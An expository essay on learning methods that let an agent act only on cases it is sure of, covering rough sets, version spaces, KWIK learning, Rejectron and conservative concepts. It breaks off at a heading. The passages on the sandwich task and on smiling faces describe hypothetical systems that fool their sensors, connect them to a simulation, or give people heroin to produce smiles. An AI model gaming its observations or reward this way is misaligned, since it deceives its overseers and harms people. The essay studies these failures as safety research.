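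In *Toward rough set based insightful reasoning in intelligent systems*, Skowron and Stepaniuk (2025) extend the theory to systems that construct things, such as robots, drugs or plans for controlling traffic lights. They want the system to produce a solution that lies in the lower approximation of the concept "good solution", which is close to the proposal for an agent that has to make a burrito. They note that examples of good solutions are often unavailable at the start. Pawlak's theorem does not help there, because a new drug belongs to no block of tested drugs. The system has to rely on failed trials, expert advice, stored knowledge and physical experiments. The lower approximation is a target for the search, and the system cannot compute it from a table beforehand.

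### Admitting blocks that are mostly good

Since one bad jar can empty the certain region, Pawlak's rule is too strict for much real data. The usual remedy is to admit a block when a large enough share of it falls under the concept. That share is the *rough membership* of each object in the block:

*μ*(*x*) = |[*x*] ∩ *C*| / |[*x*]|

On the original table, the rough membership is 1 for the bean dishes, 2/3 for the refrigerated chicken and 0 for the chicken on the counter. *Probabilistic rough sets* treat this share as the probability that an object with the block's description falls under the concept. *Three-way Decisions with Evaluative Linguistic Expressions* (Boffa and Ciucci, 2023) defines them using two thresholds, with 0 ≤ *β* < *α* ≤ 1. The positive region contains the objects with *μ*(*x*) ≥ *α*, the negative region contains those with *μ*(*x*) ≤ *β*, and the boundary contains the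 rest. Setting *α* to 1 and *β* to 0 gives Pawlak's original regions.

An early version by Pawlak, Wong and Ziarko left much less room for doubt. It admitted a block if more than half of it fell under the concept, rejected it if less than half did, and left it in the boundary only if the split was exactly even. This rule is reasonable for a program that has to give its best guess, but an agent that followed it would serve dishes from a block in which 49% were bad.

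Wojciech Ziarko introduced variable-precision rough sets, which similarly let the designer choose how much error a block may contain. The parameter is also called *β*. *Variable Precision Rough Sets* points out that Ziarko used it for the share of errors, which must be below 0.5, while some later authors use it for the share of correct classifications, which must be above 0.5. So a *β* of 0.4 in Ziarko's sense admits the same blocks as a *β* of 0.6 in the other.

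A threshold makes the certain region larger and less fragile. With *α* at 0.8, the bean block stays in the region after the poisonous dish is added, because five of its six members are edible. With *α* at 0.6, the original table yields eight dishes to serve instead of five, but one of them is dish 8. The proof for Pawlak's lower approximation no longer works, because a block can now be in the region without lying entirely inside *C*.

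A weaker guarantee remains, that at least a share *α* of the whole region is good, because the blocks do not overlap and at least a share *α* of each one is good. For *α* = 0.6, a dish drawn at random from the region is edible with probability 7/8, and one drawn from the refrigerated chicken is edible with probability 2/3. Because the limit applies to each block separately, a very reliable block cannot make up for one whose share of good cases is below *α*. That would partly satisfy the patient who wanted to know about her own test result, provided the table recorded her rare condition. Within a block, though, the guarantee does not help distinguish dish 8 from dishes 6 and 7. It also covers only the tested dishes. Extending it to new ones requires the same inductive assumption as before, or a method such as conformal prediction, which uses separate labelled cases to set its error rate.

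The designer also can no longer check requirements one at a time. Greco and colleagues note that under Pawlak's lower approximation, an object is surely in both of two concepts exactly when it is surely in each of them. An agent that is sure a dish is edible and sure it is free of nuts can therefore serve it to someone with a nut allergy. Pawlak, Wong and Ziarko show that in the probabilistic model, an object that is surely in both concepts is still surely in each, but one that is surely in each may not be surely in both.

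For example, dishes 6 and 7 in the refrigerated chicken block are edible. Suppose dishes 7 and 8 are free of nuts. With *α* at 0.6, the block passes both tests, since two of its three dishes meet each requirement. But only dish 7 is both edible and free of nuts, so an agent that ran the tests separately and picked a dish from the block at random would give the customer something unsuitable two times out of three. The errors can add up even with strict thresholds. If a task has ten requirements and a block meets each of them 95% of the time, as few as half of its members may meet all ten. A designer who uses thresholds should therefore apply them to the combined requirement.

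### Accept, reject or defer

In a *three-way decision*, the agent accepts what is in the positive region, rejects what is in the negative region, and defers its decision about what is in the boundary. With *α* at 0.9 and *β* at 0.1, the canteen's agent serves the beans, throws away the chicken from the counter, and holds back the chicken from the fridge. One can set *α* and *β* by weighing how bad a wrong acceptance, a wrong rejection and a delay would be.

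Boffa and Ciucci give an example about adding morning buses to the University of Buenos Aires. The blocks are the areas of the city where students live, and the concept is the set of students who usually take a bus between 7 and 8 am. An area gets more buses if the share of its students who travel then is "extremely big" to a degree of at least 0.6. It gets none if the degree is at most 0.3, and otherwise the planners postpone the decision. Boffa and Ciucci use ordinary words so that people without technical training can understand the reasons for a decision, but readers may not realize from these words how strict a rule is. On their formula for "extremely big", a degree of 0.6 corresponds to about 95% of the students in an area and a degree of 0.3 to about 93%, so an area where 90% of students take the bus would get no extra buses.

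Deferring helps only if new information arrives in the meantime. Boffa and Ciucci suggest that the planners could look at workers as well as students in the postponed areas. For the refrigerated chicken, the useful information is the age of each dish. A person who sees only the filling and the storage place, however experienced, can do no better than the agent, because she can't tell dishes 6, 7 and 8 apart either.

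## Agreement among all remaining hypotheses

Pawlak's theorem covers only dishes already tested, because it assumes nothing about the kind of rule that separates good dishes from bad ones. A learner that makes such an assumption can also be certain about untested cases. The burrito agent assumed that some rule of the form "edible for up to *t* hours" was true. Under any such rule, a filling that is edible at 2 hours is also edible at 1 hour, so the agent could have served the tub at 1 hour even if it had never seen a filling of that age.

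The *version space* is the set of hypotheses that classify every example correctly. For the burrito agent, it contained the seven rules with limits from 2 to 8 hours. The agent acts on a case only if every hypothesis in the version space includes it. On a single scale like this one, the narrowest rule that fits the examples covers exactly the certain region.

### Why there are no false positives

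Let *H* be the set of hypotheses the learner starts with, *V* the version space, and *h*₀ the true hypothesis. The proof needs two assumptions. The first is *realizability*, which means that *h*₀ is in *H*. The second is that the labels contain no errors, so every example has the label that *h*₀ gives it. Then:

1. *h*₀ classifies every example correctly, so it is in *V*.
2. If every hypothesis in *V* includes a case *x*, then *h*₀ includes *x*.
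3. Therefore *x* falls under the concept.

This guarantee is pointwise. The proof does not depend on where *x* came from, so the guarantee holds even for a burrito an enemy picked to fool the agent. Premise 3, that the agent's choosing does not spoil the region, therefore needs no separate defence as long as the two assumptions hold.

The proof doesn't depend on how the examples were chosen either. Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016) point out in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* that an adversary who picks unhelpful examples can make such a learner abstain more often but cannot make it wrong.

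El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) prove in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* that no other method with this guarantee can accept more cases. If two hypotheses in *V* disagree about *x*, both still fit the examples the learner has seen, so either could be true. Any label a method gives *x* would then be wrong under one of them.

### How often the hypotheses agree

Although the safety of the certain region does not depend on the distribution of cases, its size does. El-Yaniv and Wiener consider a program that sorts cases and abstains whenever the version space is divided. Suppose *H* is finite and the program has seen *m* examples drawn at random from a distribution *D*. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, its action rate on further cases from *D* is at least

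1 − (|*H*| ln 2 + ln(1/*δ*)) / *m*

With 1,000 hypotheses and *δ* at 0.05, the program needs 6,962 examples before this formula guarantees an action rate of 90%. A learner that picks one consistent hypothesis and never abstains needs only about 100 examples to reach an error rate of 10%, because the standard bound has ln |*H*| where this one has |*H*| ln 2.

These figures are for the worst case. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a class and a distribution for which no learner that guarantees zero error can do better by more than a constant factor. Rules that set a limit on a single scale are much easier. They disagree only about cases between the oldest good example and the youngest bad one, and about 50 random examples would usually shrink that gap to less than 10% of cases, even with 1,000 possible limits. The formula also counts confident rejections, which don't help an agent that needs something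 to serve.

For infinite classes there may be no guarantee. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's example, a straight line separates positive from negative points in a plane. All the points lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, like ) (, and the true line runs through the gap. Any new point on either arc sticks out a little further towards the gap than the straight segment joining its nearest labelled neighbours, so some line can cut it off from them and still classify every example correctly. However many examples the learner has seen, the set of new cases on which the remaining hypotheses agree has probability zero. An ordinary learner would have no difficulty here, because almost any line through the gap classifies nearly every point correctly.

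Most data do not lie on two such arcs. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that when cases come from a mixture of bell-shaped clouds, a straight-line learner's action rate approaches 100% as examples accumulate. But a 1990 result by Kivinen, cited in *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020), shows that a learner that may never err needs exponentially many examples to learn rectangles, even when the cases are spread evenly.

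### Checking agreement without a full list

A version space is often too large to list. Rivest and Sloan kept their lists short by having a teacher break a complicated concept into simple parts and teach them in order. Their tax example takes seven steps, each of which combines two things already available with "and" or "or". For instance, the learner is taught "my child or my parent" before "dependent". For each part, the learner keeps every candidate that fits the examples. When learning a later part, it discards any example on which its candidates for an earlier part disagree, so that uncertainty about the earlier part cannot cause errors in the later one. The method depends on a teacher who already knows the right parts.

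When the hypotheses are straight lines, El-Yaniv and Wiener's method doesn't need to list all the remaining ones. To check a new case, the program adds it to the examples as a positive and looks for a line that separates the positives from the negatives, then does the same with the case as a negative. If both attempts succeed, the remaining hypotheses disagree about the case and the program abstains.

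Khani and colleagues apply the unanimity rule to a program that turns questions into database queries. They assume that each word contributes fixed symbols to the query, and that these contributions add up. Suppose the training examples give the queries for "cities in Ohio", "cities in Iowa" and "area of Iowa". These examples may not determine which word contributes which symbol, but the program can still compute the query for "area of Ohio" by taking the first query, subtracting the second and adding the third. Every mapping from words to symbols that is consistent with the examples gives the same result. Because the mappings have this linear structure, the program can compare just two of them, suitably chosen at random. If these two agree on a question, then with probability 1 all the others do too.

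The researchers tested the program on GeoQuery, a standard set of 880 questions about US geography, using 600 for training and 280 for testing. It produced complete queries for 59% of the test questions, and all of those queries were correct. The best conventional system at the time had a precision and recall of 91.1%. The theorem does not explain the perfect score, because real English violates the assumption about words. "Largest", for example, means longest for a river and biggest for a city, so the researchers had to use pairs of words instead of single ones. The evidence for the program's precision is therefore roughly 165 correct queries, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.8%.

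### Learning by asking

An action rate that holds for cases from *D* is little comfort to an agent whose cases change as it acts. The KWIK framework of Li and colleagues, short for "knows what it knows", instead limits the total number of abstentions, whatever cases arrive. It works like a game:

1. An adversary picks the true hypothesis from *H*.
2. The adversary presents a case.
3. The learner either classifies the case or abstains.
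4. If it classifies the case wrongly, it loses. If it abstains, it sees the correct label.
5. The game returns to step 2. Over the whole run, the learner must keep its abstentions below a fixed limit.

When *H* is finite and the labels contain no errors, the learner can keep the version space, classify a case when all the hypotheses in it agree, and abstain when they do not. After each abstention, the learner receives a label that eliminates at least one hypothesis, and no label eliminates the true one. The learner therefore abstains at most |*H*| − 1 times.

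Suppose fillings stay edible for up to 4 hours, and the burrito agent starts with four hypotheses about this limit: 2, 4, 6 and 8 hours.

| Tub | Limits that include it | Limits that exclude it | Outcome | Limits left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | 8 | 2, 4, 6 | Agent asks: inedible | 2, 4, 6 |
| 1 hour | 2, 4, 6 | none | Agent serves it | 2, 4, 6 |
| 5 hours | 6 | 2, 4 | Agent asks: inedible | 2, 4 |
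| 3 hours | 4 | 2 | Agent asks: edible | 4 |

The agent asks three times, the maximum for four hypotheses, and never needs to ask again. If the tub at 5 hours had come first, one answer would have eliminated both the 6-hour and the 8-hour limits, and two questions would have been enough.

The limit on questions is useful when *H* is small compared with the number of possible cases. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar with one patron who starts fights and another who prevents them. With ten patrons there are 1,024 possible groups but only 90 ways to assign the two roles, so the bar's owner can predict every fight after at most 89 abstentions.

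Other classes are much less favourable. In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum consider concepts that apply to exactly one object. If one jar in 1,024 is safe and nothing marks it out in advance, a KWIK learner may have to abstain on 1,023 jars. They show that a learner that may make one mistake, and sees the label after every case, needs at most about √(2|*H*|) abstentions for any finite class, which is about 45 for 1,024 hypotheses. This learner predicts the majority's label when few enough hypotheses disagree. If the prediction is wrong, only those few hypotheses are left to sort out. But the one mistake may be a false positive, which would matter more when judging whether food is safe than when filtering spam.

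Noise also raises the number of questions the learner must ask. If a filling makes some eaters ill by chance, the learner can only estimate how often. By Li and colleagues' formula, estimating that rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 738 observations of that filling.

### Two concepts that fit the same examples

A learner's examples can fit two different concepts, as in the fable of the tank classifier that learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones. Taylor and colleagues use the term *inductive ambiguity identification* for the task of recognising this and asking which concept the user meant. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk on the same research agenda, gives the example of a classifier trained on house cats and dogs, which cannot tell from its examples whether wild cats count as cats.

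A KWIK learner avoids the mistake in the tank fable if its hypotheses include both "American tank" and "cloudy day". Both fit all the training photographs, so both stay in the version space. They give different labels to a new photograph of an American tank in sunshine, so the learner requests the correct label.

A learner whose hypotheses all concern brightness also asks questions, but only about photographs of medium brightness. Each answer helps it place the line between bright and dim more exactly, so it becomes more certain without ever considering that the user cares about tanks. Asking about borderline cases is therefore not enough to detect an inductive ambiguity. The learner needs the second concept among its hypotheses, or some way of finding it.

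### When the true hypothesis is missing

The burrito agent can fail in the same way if its set of hypotheses omits the true limit of 4 hours and contains only 2, 6 and 8. The hypotheses disagree about the tub at 3 hours, so the agent asks, learns that the filling is edible, and eliminates the 2-hour limit. Both remaining hypotheses classify the next tub, at 5 hours, as edible, so the agent serves it and the customer gets a bad burrito. The agent followed the method exactly, and every label it received was correct.

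The agent will not discover the mistake by itself. Li and colleagues' algorithm includes a check for an empty version space, which would show that the truth was never in *H*. But in the KWIK game the learner sees a label only when its hypotheses disagree. With only two possible labels, at least one hypothesis always matches the answer, so the version space never becomes empty. If the agent later asks about a tub at 7 hours, it eliminates the 8-hour limit and then serves tubs at 5 and 6 hours without asking. To catch the error, someone would have to test the cases the agent is sure about.

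A wrong label can have the same effect, because it may eliminate the true hypothesis. Khani and colleagues deal with this by keeping every hypothesis that conflicts with at most a chosen number of labels. This restores the guarantee if the number is high enough, but it enlarges the version space and shrinks the certain region.

Adding hypotheses makes it less likely that the true one is missing, but it can only shrink the certain region, since each new hypothesis must also agree. In the extreme case, *H* contains every possible way of dividing the cases. Every hypothesis that fits the examples then has a counterpart that differs from it only on the next tub, so the agent can be sure only of cases it has already seen. A larger set of hypotheses therefore makes premise 1 more plausible and premise 2 less so. MIRI's talk expresses doubt that any set could be large enough to contain the truth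 about the real world, since "your hypotheses need to fit in your head."

Learning theorists call a method *agnostic* if it does not assume realizability. According to Taylor and colleagues, Szita and Szepesvári developed an agnostic version of KWIK in 2011 that works in some cases where the correct hypothesis is missing. But even for linear hypotheses, the number of labels it needs may grow exponentially with the number of features. If each extra feature doubled the number of labels, going from 10 features to 30 would require about a million times as many.

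Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, set a different goal. They show that, under certain conditions, a learner that may abstain can match the best hypothesis in its set on every case it classifies. However, the best hypothesis may still misclassify some cases. If the candidate limits are 2, 6 and 8 hours and the true limit is 4, the 2-hour and 6-hour limits tie for best, each misclassifying two of the twenty tubs. An agent that matched the 6-hour limit would still serve the bad tubs at 5 and 6 hours.

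MIRI's talk proposes a different assumption, called a *grain of truth*. The learner assigns a probability to each hypothesis, and these probabilities may be wrong, but none may be more than *k* times too low. Early results suggested that a learner could then avoid catastrophic errors in at least some settings, though someone still has to justify the choice of *k*.

### Accepting a few errors on unfamiliar cases

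Complete agreement is a strict requirement partly because a single far-fetched hypothesis can veto a case. Goldwasser and colleagues relax it. Their learner has labelled examples from one distribution, *P*, and a batch of unlabelled new cases that may come from anywhere, including an adversary. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. It picks a hypothesis *h* that fits the labelled examples.
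2. It looks for another hypothesis that agrees with *h* on the labelled examples but disagrees with it on many of the new cases.
3. It rejects every case on which the two disagree.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it finds no such hypothesis.

The algorithm ignores disagreements that affect only a few of the new cases. The certain region can therefore be large even for straight lines, but the learner can get a few of the cases in it wrong. The formal requirement, called *PQ learning*, is that with high probability the share of new cases that the learner accepts and gets wrong, plus the share of cases from *P* that it rejects, is at most *ε*. If the new cases are nothing like the old ones, the learner may reject them all.

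The learner needs to see the whole batch before it decides. Otherwise an adversary could find one case that *h* gets wrong and submit it a thousand times. In the batch, the copies look suspicious together, because a hypothesis that disagrees with *h* about one of them disagrees about all thousand.

The guarantee holds only on average, so an agent that picks its own case from the batch could still pick one of the errors. Rejectron also assumes realizability. If the best hypothesis instead has an error rate of *η* on both old and new cases, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections much below √*η*. When *η* is 1%, the combined rate can therefore be on the order of 10%.

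Later work has made this kind of learning more practical. Rejectron relies on a subroutine that finds the hypothesis with the fewest errors on any set of labeled examples, which can be very slow. According to *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (2026), the first fully efficient algorithms appeared in 2024, for a simpler task in which the learner may refuse a whole batch but not single cases. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that a method for refusing whole batches can be converted into one that refuses individual cases.

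*Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies Rejectron to an agent that imitates an expert in a changed environment. The agent has a separate test for each step of its task and stops at the first situation that fails the test. Longer tasks need stricter tests because an error at any step can spoil the rest, and the number of demonstrations the analysis requires grows with the square of the number of steps. The learner also needs unlabelled records of the situations the expert would meet in the new environment, which may be hard to get before anyone has worked there.

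An agent that meets its cases one at a time cannot wait for a batch. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) studies a stream of *T* cases in which some come from a fixed distribution and an adversary inserts the others. The learner sees the correct label after every case. Its total error counts every mistake and every abstention on a genuine case, but not abstentions on inserted cases. Earlier work showed that a learner that knows the distribution can keep this total growing only with the logarithm of *T*. Edelman and Goel prove that without this knowledge the total can grow at least as fast as √*T*, even for very simple concepts. For straight lines in a plane, the class for which complete agreement failed on the two arcs, they give a method whose total error grows roughly as *T* to the power 2/3, which is 10,000 in a stream of a million cases, ignoring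 constants.

Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, count mistakes and unnecessary abstentions separately. Their algorithm, AbstainBoost, keeps both to a vanishing share of the stream for a wide range of concepts, provided that the adversary fixes its insertions in advance. They also prove that a learner cannot always make both numbers small. For one simple class and any *α* between 0 and 1, some adversary forces the learner to expect at least *T*^*α*/32 mistakes or at least *T*^(1−*α*)/2 unnecessary abstentions over a stream of *T* cases. The most important case for a cautious agent is *α* = 0, where keeping the expected number of mistakes over the whole stream below 1/32 may require abstaining unnecessarily on half of all cases.

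### Getting several hypotheses from neural networks

These methods all compare hypotheses, but ordinary training leaves a neural network with one set of weights, and so with one hypothesis. Taylor and colleagues note that such networks tend to be overconfident and do not detect ambiguities by default. They point to Bayesian neural networks, which keep a range of possible weights, and to dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and can give a rough measure of its uncertainty. Either might help with the tanks if some of the weights in the range responded to tank type and others to brightness, but neither method ensures this.

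In his work on *concept extrapolation*, Stuart Armstrong tries to produce the rival concepts deliberately, as he describes in the September 2022 AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. In his benchmark, a program learns from pictures of smiling faces with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling faces with the word "sad". It then receives unlabelled pictures in which the face and the word conflict. The program has to detect the conflict and produce a candidate concept for each feature.

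A second test shows why the number of candidates is not obvious. Each image has one handwritten digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the upper left curve of a zero would also be enough to classify these images, as would hundreds of other fragments. Armstrong uses unlabelled images to determine which features matter. If many of them have a zero above a one, the useful candidates are the top digit and the bottom digit. If they include images in which the left and right halves of a digit do not match, the useful candidates are different. Rejectron similarly uses unlabelled cases to find the disagreements that will matter in practice.

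Armstrong wants the system to extend a concept sensibly to new situations, not just hold back. But an agent designed to act only on sure cases could use the candidates from the first step and ask a person whenever those candidates disagree. At the time of the interview, his company, Aligned AI, had begun with image classification and was trying to extend the method to agents that learn from rewards. His mathematical framework was so general that he could easily construct examples in which extrapolation worked and others in which it failed. He thought the question of how well it would work for human values was more experimental than theoretical.

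Disagreement between two candidate networks is a good reason to ask, but agreement between them is much weaker evidence that a case is sure, because the zero-error theorem requires every consistent hypothesis to agree. Khani and colleagues could rely on two hypotheses only because their mappings were linear, and neural networks lack that structure. For example, two networks that have both learned to classify tanks by brightness will both classify the American tank in sunshine as Soviet.

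## Conservative concepts: rules both simple and narrow

Ordinary training produces one rule, not a set of rules to compare. A designer could instead try to make that rule narrow. On Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the research agenda by Taylor and colleagues, describes the task as finding a rule that is simple and counts as few cases as possible as positive. These two aims conflict, as his example with numbers shows.

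### Four rules for seven numbers

Someone has a category of numbers in mind. She says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. At least four rules fit her answers.

| Rule | New numbers it includes |
|---|---|
| All odd numbers | infinitely many |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 7, 9, 11, 15, 17 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7, 11, 17 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | none |

The first rule is the simplest, but it includes −1 and 9^999, which have little in common with the examples except that they are odd. The last rule can't be wrong about a new number because it never includes one. Yudkowsky wants something like the two rules in between.

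Neither of those is certain to be right. If she meant "odd numbers without a 7 in them", she would have given the same seven answers, and the rule about primes would be wrong about 7 and 17. Narrowness only limits how many mistakes a rule can make, since a rule that adds three new numbers can be wrong about at most three.

Which rules are simple is also debatable. "Primes from 3 to 19" is short for a learner that already has the concept of a prime, but a learner that first had to define "prime" might find it shorter to list the four numbers.

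### Poisons that no example shows

The *burrito problem* is Yudkowsky's name for the task of making a safe burrito after seeing five burritos and five other things, none of which contains botulinum toxin. A learner that looks for the simplest rule adds a condition only when it needs one to separate the examples, so these examples would not lead it to add "and not poisonous". The designer could include a burrito with botulinum toxin among the negative examples, but the learner might still accept one with ricin. If she added ricin too, it might accept one with radioactive iodine-131. A narrow rule could exclude all three, even if no one had thought of them, because the five good burritos contained none of them.

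Readers of the Arbital page asked whether this was just a classifier strongly weighted against false positives. One suggested counting a false positive as 100 times as bad as a false negative. Yudkowsky answered that every classifier is supposed to avoid false positives, and that the difficulty is in saying how. The number example supports him. A penalty affects only the kinds of false positive that appear in the training data, and "all odd numbers" makes no mistakes on the seven examples, so even a penalty of a million would not count against it.

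Taylor and colleagues considered how other existing techniques would handle the task of making a fairly average screwdriver. One technique trains a classifier and builds the object it most confidently classifies as a screwdriver. This tends to produce strange objects, because the training data contain few near misses. Adding strange objects as negative examples helps only partly, since people find them hard to label and the classifier will still accept others. A second technique trains one network to make screwdrivers and another to tell them from real ones. This can be too strict, because if the second network distinguishes shades of paint more finely than the first can mix them, no new screwdriver will pass.

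The rule also has to describe burritos, not pictures of them. A safe burrito and a poisoned one can produce the same camera image, so a rule about images would include both or neither. Taylor and colleagues describe a system that learns to put a sandwich in a room, using data from a camera, a scale and a button that a person presses when food is there. Together, a printed photograph, a rock of the right weight and a person fooled into pressing the button would produce the same data as a sandwich.

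Taylor and colleagues suggest that the system could learn a description of the world that helps it predict what it would observe next. Moving the camera would expose the photograph, so this description would have to distinguish it from a sandwich. But the system might instead connect its sensors to a simulation in which every later observation matches what it would observe with a real sandwich. One possible remedy is to look at how the system got there, since just before entering the simulation it could still have found that the room was empty. They think this idea needs more work.

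### Unusual steps in a plan

A system could also make an ordinary burrito in a dangerous way. Yudkowsky therefore proposes *conservative planning*, which favours plans similar to the usual ones or to those people have already approved. The system would buy ingredients and cook them rather than build a nanomachine that assembles burritos. In another of his examples, a game character learns to move a box by watching human players run around. If the character can fly but the players never did, a conservative plan keeps it on the ground.

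An unusual plan is sometimes better in other ways. If the nanomachine would have the fewest side effects, the system could flag that step and ask the user to check it. This keeps more options open than banning unusual steps, but it helps only if the user can tell whether the nanomachine is safe.

Staying close to the examples does not guarantee a good result. Yudkowsky considers a system that learns its goal from smiling faces. With a simple rule, it might turn everything within reach into tiny molecular smiley faces. With a narrow rule, its goal might include only the smiles of people who feel pleasure. A conservative planner might then give people heroin, because existing drugs already cause such smiles. He presents this as closer to what the designers wanted, but not as a solution.

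### The least consistent concept

Learning theory defines "as few cases as possible" exactly. Sharma and Sun (2025), in *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents*, call a hypothesis *least* if it fits all the examples and lies inside every other hypothesis that fits them. If the true hypothesis is in the class and the labels are correct, the least hypothesis lies inside the true one and so has no false positives. It can err only by leaving out good cases, which is why theorists call this *one-sided error*.

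A least hypothesis always exists if the class is *closed under intersection*, meaning that the cases shared by several hypotheses also form a hypothesis. Rectangles are the standard example. Suppose a pickled filling is edible if its salt is between two limits and its vinegar is between two others. On a graph of salt against vinegar, every such rule is an upright rectangle, and the overlap of two such rectangles is also an upright rectangle.

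The agent has seen five edible fillings. In grams of salt and vinegar per portion, they contain (1, 5), (2, 4), (3, 3), (4, 2) and (5, 1). The smallest rectangle around them runs from 1 to 5 g of each. This is also the certain region that the agent would get by comparing all the rectangles in the version space, for the following reasons:

1. Let *g* be the overlap of all hypotheses that include every positive example. Because the class is closed under intersection, *g* is a hypothesis.
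2. The true hypothesis includes every positive example, so *g* lies inside it. Therefore *g* excludes every negative example and is in the version space.
3. Every hypothesis in the version space includes the positive examples, so *g* lies inside all of them.

Since *g* is in the version space and inside every member of it, it contains exactly the cases that all the members classify as positive. Looking for the narrowest rule therefore gives the same region as Taylor and colleagues' suggestion that a conservative concept could consist of the unambiguously positive cases. To find this region, the agent needs only the lowest and highest value of each feature among the good fillings. It doesn't have to list any hypotheses or use the negative examples.

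This makes the hope about poisons more precise. If the agent also records the amount of ricin in each filling, and all five good fillings contain none, the smallest box around them excludes any filling with ricin, even though nobody has shown the agent one.

The agent needs a moderate number of examples. The smallest rectangle can miss good fillings only near the four edges of the true one. We can mark off a strip along each edge that contains 2.5% of all fillings. If the agent has seen a filling from each strip, it misses at most 10% of fillings, and 174 random examples are enough for a 95% chance of this. With 20 features there are 40 edges, and 2,671 examples are enough by the same argument.

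Kivinen showed that a learner that may never err in either direction needs exponentially many examples to learn rectangles. Such a learner must be right when it says "no" as well as when it says "yes", but an agent that only needs something to serve can treat "no" and "not sure" alike.

Some classes have no least hypothesis. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (Attias, Blum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of concepts made of two intervals. Suppose the concept covers every number from 1/4 to 3/4 except a single unknown number *b*. Random examples will almost certainly never include *b*, and any number the learner hasn't seen might be the missing one. The only numbers that every remaining hypothesis includes are therefore the positive examples, so the certain region is just a list of those examples.

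Some wrong labels affect the least hypothesis more than others. If someone mistakenly marks a filling with 9 g of salt and 3 g of vinegar as edible, the smallest rectangle stretches to 9 g of salt for every amount of vinegar from 1 to 5 g. Mistakenly marking a good filling as inedible leaves the rectangle unchanged, so the designer should check the positive labels most carefully.

### When the cases move towards the rule

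Publishing a rule often changes the cases it applies to. Attias and colleagues study applicants for a loan or a job who know the rule and, if it would reject them, improve until it accepts them, if they can. The improvement is real, as when a student studies for an exam. A rule errs if it accepts someone who is unqualified after any such change, or rejects someone who is qualified and can't reach an accepted position. If an applicant could move to several accepted positions, Attias and colleagues assume the applicant moves to the worst one.

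For example, suppose students' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, those with at least 60 are qualified, and anyone can gain up to 5 points by studying. The school doesn't know that the cutoff is 60. It sets its pass mark at the lowest score among past students who turned out to be qualified, say 63. Students between 58 and 63 study until they reach 63, and all of them are then qualified. The school makes no errors, although its pass mark is 3 points too high.

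If the pass mark were 58, only 2 points too low, students between 53 and 58 could study just enough to pass and still be unqualified. The school would wrongly accept them and the students already between 58 and 60, a total of 7% of all students. Any mark from 60 to 65 gives zero error, and records of 59 random past students are enough to find one with 95% probability. In standard learning theory, by contrast, a finite number of random examples can make the error small but not reliably zero.

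Attias and colleagues prove that the least consistent hypothesis works for every possible pattern of movement if the class is closed under intersection and has a finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of cases that its hypotheses can label in every possible way. This is because the least consistent hypothesis accepts only qualified people, so everyone who moves to be accepted ends up qualified. It wrongly rejects only qualified people who are outside the accepted region and can't get in, and these errors become rare with enough examples.

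Premise 3 says that choosing within the region does not spoil it. The guarantee survives here, even though people select their positions after seeing the rule, because the region lies wholly inside the concept. A single false positive, such as the missing number *b*, can cause a large error. Suppose numbers below 1/4 or above 3/4 can move anywhere, and those in between can't move at all. If the learner accepts only a few of the middle numbers, it wrongly rejects many that are stuck. If it accepts most of them, it probably accepts *b*, and every number from outside may move there. Attias and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee an expected error below 25%, although *b* has probability zero and an ordinary test would never reveal it.

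Sharma and Sun determine exactly when a learner that must choose its rule from the class can succeed for every pattern of movement. The VC dimension must be finite, and a least hypothesis must exist whenever the examples include at least one negative. If all the examples are positive, any hypothesis that fits them will do, because nearly everyone is then already qualified and has no need to move. An agent that chooses its own burritos should not use this exception, because it might choose one of the few false positives that the exception permits, even though they hardly affect the average.

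Another example from Sharma and Sun shows why a simple majority of hypotheses isn't enough. Suppose an unqualified student can take any of ten courses, and nine of them would make her qualified. The learner has ten hypotheses, each with a different course as the useless one. Every course is useful under nine of the ten, so a majority vote approves them all, and in the worst case every such student takes the useless one. The only feedback is that the learner made a mistake. Since all ten hypotheses classify the student the same way before she takes the course, the learner can't eliminate any of them, and it repeats the mistake indefinitely. Sharma and Sun's version approves a course only if it is useful under at least 10/11 of the hypotheses. It also changes how the learner eliminates hypotheses, and makes at most 25 mistakes in this example, however many students apply.

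Attias and colleagues also tested cautious models on three real data sets and one artificial one. Models with a heavier penalty for false positives often made more errors at first, but their errors fell quickly as rejected cases improved, reaching zero in some tests.

These results depend on cases being able to move, and a tub of filling can't become fresher. They also ignore the effort of moving, even though a student with 61 points was already qualified and had to study anyway. An agent that makes its own burritos is in a better position than one that sorts finished tubs, because it can change the recipe until the burrito falls inside the region. Attias and colleagues show that in the extreme, where every case can move anywhere, one known positive example is enough.

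Even the bare list can then be useful. Sharma and Sun prove that memorising the positive examples works for any concept if every case can move a certain distance in any direction and the positive cases are not too thinly scattered. But if the cases are evenly spread, halving that distance multiplies the number of examples needed by about four with two features and about a thousand with ten. The screwdriver maker that accepts only its 10,000 examples can't benefit, because it can get close to an example but never match one exactly.

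### Christiano's objection

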